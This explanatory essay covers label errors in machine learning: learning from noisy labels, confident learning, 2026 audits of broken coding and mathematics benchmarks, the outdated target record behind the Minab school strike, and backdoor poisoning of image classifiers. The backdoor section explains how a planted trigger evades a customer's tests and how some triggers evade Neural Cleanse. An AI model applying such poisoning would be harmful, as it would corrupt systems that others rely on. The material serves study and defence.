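Large networks can memorise wrong labels, even random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. One network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on the test images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Another network fitted 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet.

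Yet networks often learn well from partly wrong labels, because they learn some patterns before others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from different random settings and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the exceptions later.

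The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains why. During training, correctly labelled wolves all push the network's settings in roughly the same direction, while random errors push them in different directions and largely cancel out. A developer who stops training early can therefore keep the pattern and avoid some of the memorisation. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could slow the memorisation of noise without harming performance on real data.

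A network can learn to classify accurately even when random errors outnumber correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in a set of handwritten digits, and the network still recognised more than 90% of test digits. About ten of every 100 random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and each of the other nine gets about ten. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, certain networks can tolerate evenly spread errors as long as their share stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and the share in the 2017 experiment was about 90 out of 101, or 89%. Training with so many errors requires much more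 data.

A network that has memorised random errors also doesn't seem to learn a consistent false rule from them. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones.

Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. An annotator is more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Using confident learning, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 missile images in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", another of its classes. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could also learn despite errors that favoured easily confused classes. But if most labels for a class are wrong in the same way, the network learns the wrong label instead.

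The mistakes may also depend on the particular picture, as when the hurried annotator in the first section labeled pictures by their background. A larger network may be better at learning such a rule. Arpit and colleagues found that bigger networks did better on a noisy version of the handwritten digits, perhaps because they could memorize the noise without disturbing the rest of what they had learned. Memorizing noise in this way doesn't help when the errors follow a pattern.

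### Correcting for a known pattern of errors

If a developer knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, training can allow for it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) puts these rates in a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. Suppose annotators call 60% of wolves huskies but always recognise a husky:

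T = [ 0.4  0.6 ; 0  1 ]

The first row is for wolves and the second for huskies. In backward correction, training multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T:

T⁻¹ = [ 2.5  −1.5 ; 0  1 ]

A picture labelled "wolf" then has the loss 2.5·ℓ(wolf) − 1.5·ℓ(husky), and one labelled "husky" keeps its usual loss, ℓ(husky). A real wolf gets the first label 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time, so its expected loss is

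0.4 · [2.5·ℓ(wolf) − 1.5·ℓ(husky)] + 0.6 · ℓ(husky) = ℓ(wolf)

This is the loss it would have had with a correct label. On average, the correction undoes the errors even though most wolves have the wrong label.

Forward correction changes the predictions instead, as *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) explains. If the model assigns a 100% probability to a picture showing a wolf, T converts this into a 40% probability that the annotator will write "wolf" and a 60% probability that the annotator will write "husky". Training then compares these probabilities with the labels in the data.

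Both methods need T, which the developer rarely knows. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), backward correction estimates T from the outputs of a network first trained without correction. The table in confident learning provides another estimate. Backward correction also needs T to have an inverse. If annotators label wolves and huskies by tossing a coin, T has no inverse because the labels contain no information about which animal is shown.

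The most doubtful assumption is that labeling errors depend only on the true class. Confident learning also makes this assumption, which implies that an annotator is as likely to mislabel a husky on snow as a husky on grass.

### What confident learning misses

The hurried annotator's labels show how badly this assumption can fail. He mislabelled 225 of the 250 huskies on snow and 225 of the 250 wolves off snow. Suppose a network trained on his labels classifies by background, giving every picture with snow a 95% probability of "wolf" and every picture without snow a 95% probability of "husky". The threshold for each class is then about 0.91.

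The method would then flag the 25 huskies on snow and the 25 wolves off snow that he had labelled correctly, and it would miss all 450 of his mistakes. A developer who deleted the flagged pictures would remove the only evidence that the labels were wrong.

A noise matrix wouldn't help either. He mislabelled 45% of the wolves and 45% of the huskies, and a matrix with those rates implies that a group mostly labelled "wolf" consists of wolves. Huskies on snow, 90% of which he labelled "wolf", would still be treated as wolves.

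Even in carefully labelled data, some rare examples look like errors. In the benchmark study, the method flagged a correctly labelled photograph of an aeroplane because it showed the view from the cockpit, and another of a sewing machine because it showed only part of the machine. Removing such pictures automatically would introduce a new selection bias against unusual images.

People can also make the same mistake as the model. One ImageNet picture labelled "tick" shows a wind scorpion, which belongs to a different order of arachnids from true scorpions. The model proposed "scorpion", and the workers agreed. Experts reviewing the same images chose "neither" more often than the workers did, probably because the experts had time to look things up. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match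 well with those that people recognised. Confident learning is useful for deciding which labels to check first, but it is not a reliable way to certify that the rest are correct.

### Audits of AI benchmarks in 2026

The tests developers now use to compare AI models often require the model to write a working program or solve a mathematical problem. The label in such a test is an answer key or a set of automatic checks, and it can be wrong just as an image label can.

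SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it, which come from the programmers' original fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

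In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required details that the problem didn't specify. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. In 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the problem didn't mention. For example, the original programmers had solved three issues at once, but the problem described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

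OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, so the apparent slowdown in progress was probably due in part to the test.

Some models passed the faulty checks because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, and the model recalled it from a software project's release notes.

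OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, also adopted it to track AI capabilities, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

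Not all of the faults lowered scores. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One reason is that some checks accepted incomplete fixes, which was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks. Another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, is that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, which had already led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to drop the test.

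OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it covers only tasks that reject good solutions. The engineers' figure drops to about 25% without the tasks whose main fault was leniency.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematical problems written by experts and published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The model submits its answer as a short program, and a script checks it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath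 Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In the hardest tier, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems. Scores rose after the corrections but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to a repost of Epoch's announcements in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

If these audits start from answers that look suspicious, they miss wrong labels that models agree with, as confident learning does. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it could not find checks that models wrongly passed.

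### Deciding whether a model is ready

OpenAI states that benchmark results inform its decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Such decisions often depend on whether a score is above a threshold. Corrections to ImageNet and FrontierMath had little effect on the ranking of the models, but those to FrontierMath raised the scores. Errors in an answer key are therefore more likely to mislead people who need to know whether a model is good enough than people who only need to know which model is best.

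Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model can solve 90% of them, but 16% of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. If those tasks are no harder than the others, the model will score 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%, and the company will release it without the safeguards. The same error would lead a customer choosing a programming assistant to reject a good one. Tests that accept wrong solutions raise scores and cause the opposite mistakes.

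Wrong labels in a test can reverse the ranking of two models if one of them has learned the same errors. For example, a test might contain 1,000 pictures, 100 of them mislabelled. Models A and B each classify 855 of the other 900 correctly. On the mislabelled pictures, A classifies 95 correctly and never gives the false label, while B classifies 45 correctly and gives the false label for 50. A therefore classifies 950 pictures correctly and B only 900, but B scores 90.5% and A 85.5% because the test counts B's 50 false labels as correct.

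Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting the test labels even if the budget then allows only lower-quality labels for training. A developer can start by checking a random sample, which will include examples where the models agree with the existing labels. If 16% of the labels are wrong, checking 200 examples will estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. At the ImageNet experts' pace of 67 seconds per picture, one reviewer could do this in under four hours. Reviewers should write down their own answers before seeing the existing labels, so that those labels don't influence them.

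## A school recorded as a military site at Minab

The answer keys in the last section were wrong from the start. A record can also be accurate at first and become wrong when the thing it describes changes.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

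Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The highest figure, from Iranian state media, is 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The number 168 is the total in one count and the number of children in another, which may explain part of the difference.

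The Pentagon had not published its investigation of the strike by late November 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. A full investigation followed, and lawmakers said that an officer from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, submitted a first version in April, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay the release until after the elections. After the elections, Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) still relied on the March reporting for the cause, and on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*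 (2026) wrote that the causes had not been named. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

### How the record went out of date

A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times. Bloomberg's investigation found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and was active on social media. The naval base remained in use less than 100 yards away.

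At least one American analyst noticed the change and, officials told Bloomberg, recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the database. Citing the New York Times, it also reports that the images used for the strike were seven years old. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

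A check of the record when it was first written might have found no error, because the site had belonged to the military. The risk of error grew as the record aged. Suppose 1% of the sites on a target list change use each year. After seven years, 1 − 0.99⁷ of the records, or about 7%, will be out of date. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain about 68 wrong records, even if every record was correct when written. Most of those 68 sites might be empty depots, but nobody could tell from the list which ones were schools.

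This is misattribution, because the record still identified the place as a military facility after it had become a school. The reported fault lay in that record, which an AI-assisted process relied on. Retraining a model on better images would not have corrected the record, and even a flawless model would have treated the school as a military target if it relied on the record. No public evidence shows that a trained model misread an image of the school because of its training data, or that anyone tampered with the record. The New Indian Express also notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack.

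### From the record to the target list

The process ran on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, into a single picture for planners. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to help rank targets by strategic importance. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and was among the system's recommended targets for the first day.

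How Maven weighs its inputs is not public, but such an error can survive in the way fusion software generally combines reports. The software has to group reports that concern the same object, and for a building it can do this by location. At Minab, reports of military activity at the neighbouring base could also have seemed to fit the school's old classification as a military site.

Copies of a record can also look like independent evidence. Suppose a planner starts with even odds that a building is military and receives three reports, each three times as likely if the building is military as if it is civilian. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If all three repeat the same old database entry, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A planner who doesn't know that the reports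 share a source will be far too confident.

Ranking adds to the problem because it compares the importance of targets without checking whether they have been identified correctly. The IRGC's naval division was high on Centcom's priority list, so the wrong classification probably moved the school up the ranking.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviewers offer little protection if they all rely on the same record. Suppose five reviewers each had a 50% chance of recognising the school in a recent photograph, independently of the others. The chance that all five would miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the reviewers read only the database entry, none of them can recognise the school, however many there are.

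One check used fresh observation, but only in some cases. According to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), human reviewers usually look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images from different dates. At Minab, however, the anomaly was hard to notice without comparing old and new images, so someone would have had to suspect the problem before requesting the check meant to reveal it. It is unknown whether anyone requested it.

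Reviewers also had little time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

### Whether people or AI were to blame

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said the people who compiled the target list had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school.

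Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes, including outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

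In both accounts, people left the record uncorrected, but the accounts differ on whether the software made people less careful. The later account probably deserves more weight on this point because its sources worked on the investigation, but outsiders can't judge how much the investigators blamed AI until the Pentagon publishes their report. The argument that AI would have caught the error is also incomplete, because a system can find a school on the internet only if someone has set it up to look, and Maven apparently wasn't doing this for every target.

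CNN's reporting makes it harder to blame either the software or the analysts alone. Cohen recounts that, according to CNN's sources, the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings called for the old intelligence to be verified again. If these accounts are right, some commanders knew that the records might be wrong, even though the later reviewers were confident in them.

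Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software it uses. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

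### Checks on what a place is now

Several of the checks that could have caught the error already existed in some form. The table separates them from later additions and proposals.

| Check | Before the strike | Since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about old records | Existed, but commanders could bypass them | An outside analyst has proposed periodic reviews of target lists |
| Links between databases | Missing for at least two intelligence databases | Targeting experts hope for more links; MARS remains unfinished |
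| Comparison with recent images | Available if a reviewer flagged an anomaly | No reported requirement to do it for every target |
| Comparison with public sources | People could search; no automatic check reported | An automatic check against services such as Google Maps is a proposal |
| Halt when sources disagree | A legal duty to stop once an error is apparent; no automatic halt reported | Maven can now flag inconsistencies; no automatic halt reported |

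Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, proposed periodic reviews, according to The Truth International. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new feature in Maven re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. No independent test of the feature is public.

Another safeguard, an optional procedure called target vetting, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it for Minab. A further safeguard, review by civilian harm specialists, had become routine but was not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and the officials told Bloomberg that no specialist reviewed the site. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

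The date on a record can show that a site needs another look, but not whether the site has changed. If most records on a list are old, most will carry a warning, and people in a hurry may learn to dismiss the warnings. Comparing old and new images helps more because it picks out the sites that look different. The analyst's note from 2019 would have helped even more, since someone had already done the work, but the people choosing targets could see it only if the databases were linked.

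Public sources are easy to search, and at Minab they would have been informative. They can also be wrong or deliberately false. For example, an army could label a barracks as a school on an online map. Disagreement between a map and a target record is therefore a reason to put the target on hold until someone has examined the site, rather than to delete it automatically.

A halt of this kind need not stop a whole campaign, because it would delay only the doubtful targets. If comparing images and public sources raised doubts about 70 of 1,000 targets, and an analyst needed four hours to resolve each, the work would take 280 hours, or one eight-hour day for 35 analysts. The real numbers could be much higher. To be effective, the halt would have to stay in place until someone recorded new evidence of what the site was. If a commander could lift it by approving the target, it would be no stronger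 than the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed.

The military could also have tested the list before the war by drawing 100 of the 1,000 targets at random and looking at recent images of each. If 7% of the records were out of date, the sample would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. It would probably not have included the school, but analysts would have learned that the list was unsafe to use without further checks.

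### The separate risk of biased training data

In 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) analysed how biased training data could make a military system misidentify civilians or fail to detect them. This risk differs from the one at Minab because it arises even when the system's images and records are all up to date.

A military model could use a style of clothing as a shortcut for recognising fighters and misidentify a farmer who wears it. It could also fail to detect people in wheelchairs because few appeared in its training images. Both errors resemble those of the X-ray networks.

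The US Air Force had a comparable failure outside combat in 2021, when an experimental targeting system was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data, according to Military Times. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. No public evidence connects those figures with the strike on the school.

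The two risks could occur together if the military automated the comparison of satellite images. A model trained mostly on images of bases might detect a new hangar but miss a football pitch and painted walls. Before relying on such a model, the military would need to test it on sites known to have changed from military to civilian use.

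## A traffic-sign classifier with a planted trigger

Unlike the error in the outdated record of the school at Minab, the next fault was deliberate. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign had a yellow sticky note on it. They wanted to know whether a customer's usual tests would reveal the fault.

The customer might be a company that sends its data to an outside firm for training or downloads a trained network and adapts it. Either way, the customer tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. An attacker therefore needs a network that classifies ordinary signs accurately and fails only on signs with the trigger.

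The researchers used 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their main trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of the sign. Two other triggers were pictures of a bomb and a flower. The researchers added copies of training images with a trigger on the sign, labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits, and trained a standard network on the enlarged set.

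| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The last column is the attack success rate. To test the trigger in the physical world, the researchers put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

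A yellow square makes any sign slightly harder to read, but that explains little of the trigger's effect. The accuracy of the network trained on clean data fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when signs of all three classes carried the square. Another network, which the researchers had trained to give marked signs a random wrong label, was only 1.3% accurate on them.

The averages do not show that accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by about five percentage points with the yellow square trigger and by 12 with the bomb. A customer who tested each class separately and knew how well an honestly trained network would perform might have become suspicious. But a customer who outsources training probably has no such network for comparison, and a drop of this size could have many innocent causes.

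### Why the trigger costs so little accuracy

Let ε be the share of training examples that carry the trigger. The average loss then has two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_ordinary(θ) + ε · L_marked(θ)

Training can make both parts small at once because unaltered pictures almost never contain the trigger. Suppose a training set has 1,000 ordinary stop signs and 1,000 ordinary speed-limit signs, and an attacker adds 50 stop signs marked with a yellow square and labelled "speed limit". A rule that uses only the sign's shape and lettering fails to match those 50 labels. The rule "speed limit if there is a yellow square, otherwise go by shape and lettering" matches every label, so training favours it. On a held-out test without yellow squares, the two rules score the same.

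Unlike snow in the wolf pictures, the yellow square has no correctly labeled counterexamples in the training data. If the developer had happened to include 50 marked stop signs with the correct label, the square would have appeared with the label "stop" as often as with "speed limit", and the attack would have been much weaker.

A large network also has the capacity to learn an extra rule, since it can memorise even random labels. In one of their sign classifiers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the activity of the other neurons.

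### Retraining for Swedish signs

The researchers then simulated a customer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish images in five classes. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an unpoisoned one. Its accuracy on marked signs was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the unpoisoned version.

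The trigger was much weaker and no longer produced the attacker's chosen answer, but it still lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the same groups of neurons still responded to it. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the researchers had amplified those neurons. The customer's own data were clean, so inspecting the Swedish images could not have revealed the cause.

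### Changed labels and correct labels

Anyone who looked at a poisoned stop sign would see at once that its label was wrong, but a spot check may not include one. If 50 pictures in 10,000 are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including any of them.

Confident learning would probably miss them too. The network used to check each label would have learned the trigger from other marked stop signs, so its predictions would match the false labels.

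In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. The network learned to use the hat as a shortcut for recognising cats, much as snow had been a shortcut for recognising wolves. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network's answer towards "cat".

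Defenders can act at different stages, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. For example, they can clean the data before training with spectral signatures, change the training itself with Deep Partition Aggregation, or examine the finished network with Neural Cleanse.

### Spectral signatures

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector, before it chooses a label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use these vectors to find poisoned images. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the developer then collects the vectors R(x) of all images with that label, subtracts their average R̄, and calculates the direction v along which they vary most. Each image gets a score:

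τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The developer removes the images with the highest scores from each class and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The developer removes 1.5 times as many images from each class as the largest number of poisoned images they think likely.

Suppose 95 of every 100 images labelled "speed limit" are genuine and five are marked stop signs. Each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger puts the centre of the marked group 12 units from the centre of the genuine one. The variance along the line between the two centres is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84, compared with 1 at right angles to it, so this line is the main direction of variation. The overall average lies 0.6 units from the centre of the genuine group, so a typical marked sign scores (12 − 0.6)², or about 130. A genuine sign two standard deviations out on the far side scores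 only about 7.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works when the squared distance between the two centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share. For the proof to apply, the distance has to be about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and about 24 at 1%. They did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method may work at shorter distances. But the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

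The method failed on raw pixels because clean images vary too much. It worked on the vectors from late layers, probably because training amplifies any feature that predicts the label as strongly as a trigger does.

The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. The trigger in the experiments below was a single coloured pixel. The last two columns show how often marked test images received the attacker's label after the removal, and how often they received it from a network trained on clean data.

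| Attack | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after removal | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The method doesn't have to find every poisoned image. In the first experiment, 57 of the 250 remained, but they were too few to keep the backdoor working. The method also removes many clean images. Because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes to catch 250 poisoned ones in a single class. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it might if the developer had little data or if rare examples were important.

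Developers have since applied the method to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses it on models that process computer code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

The method depends on the poisoned images being distinguishable from the clean ones, which is less likely if the poisoned images are correctly labeled. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images. For most of the class pairs they tested, it flagged none of the poisoned images.

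### Neural Cleanse

The spectral signatures method needs the training data, which a customer who downloads a network may never see. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that needs only the network and some clean images. It measures how small a change will make the network assign every image to a given class. Making a network without a backdoor read every sign as a speed limit would normally require repainting much of each sign, but a small square is enough if the network has a backdoor.

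For each class t, an algorithm searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second term is the total size of the mask multiplied by a weight λ. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs this search for up to 300 steps per class and stops early if the network's average confidence in the target class reaches 99%.

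The user then compares the sizes of the masks, using a calculation described in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). Suppose the masks for seven classes have sizes of 15, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 120. The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask is 80 below the median, so its anomaly index is 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.

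The same paper claims that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This is doubtful, because the probability also depends on how common backdoors are and on the number of classes. If mask sizes in a network without a backdoor followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With 43 classes of traffic signs, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The original experiment had only three classes, so one mask could look like an outlier just because the other two happened to be similar in size.

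If the alarm is correct, the trigger found by the search can also be used to repair the network. As *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains, the user stamps the recovered trigger onto held-out images, keeps their true labels and retrains the network on them. These images are the counterexamples that the original training data lacked. The recovered trigger need not look exactly like the attacker's, provided it activates the same behaviour.

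The test assumes that the trigger is small and stays the same from image to image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a trigger resembling a natural reflection can look unobtrusive to people but change many pixels, making its mask too large for the test to flag. The paper also notes that the search sometimes finds a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

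### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much of the system each poisoned example can affect, rather than trying to find the poison. A fixed formula assigns every training example to one of k parts. For images, the formula adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. Since the result depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting one image cannot move another to a different part. They train a separate network on each part, and the networks vote on the class, with the most votes deciding the output.

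Suppose 250 networks look at a sign, and 170 vote for "stop", 79 for "speed limit" and one for "warning". A poisoned picture that someone adds to the data lands in one part and can change only one vote. At worst, it moves that vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 91 by two. After 45 such pictures, "stop" would still win by 125 to 124. In general, apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of additions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

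ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second class, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing picture counts as deleting one and adding another, because the new version may land in a different part. The vote in the example is therefore safe against 22 altered pictures.

The guarantee also holds when the data are already poisoned. If the vote is 170 to 79 and the data contain no more than 45 added pictures, networks trained without those pictures would have given the same answer, however the attacker chose them and whether or not their labels are correct.

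This means only that the poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the protection extends to marked inputs only if the mark would not cause networks trained on clean data to misclassify them. A note that covered the word "STOP" might cause such an error even without poisoning.

The defense lowers accuracy because each network learns from a small fraction of the data. The last column below gives the number of additions or deletions at which only half of the test images are still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

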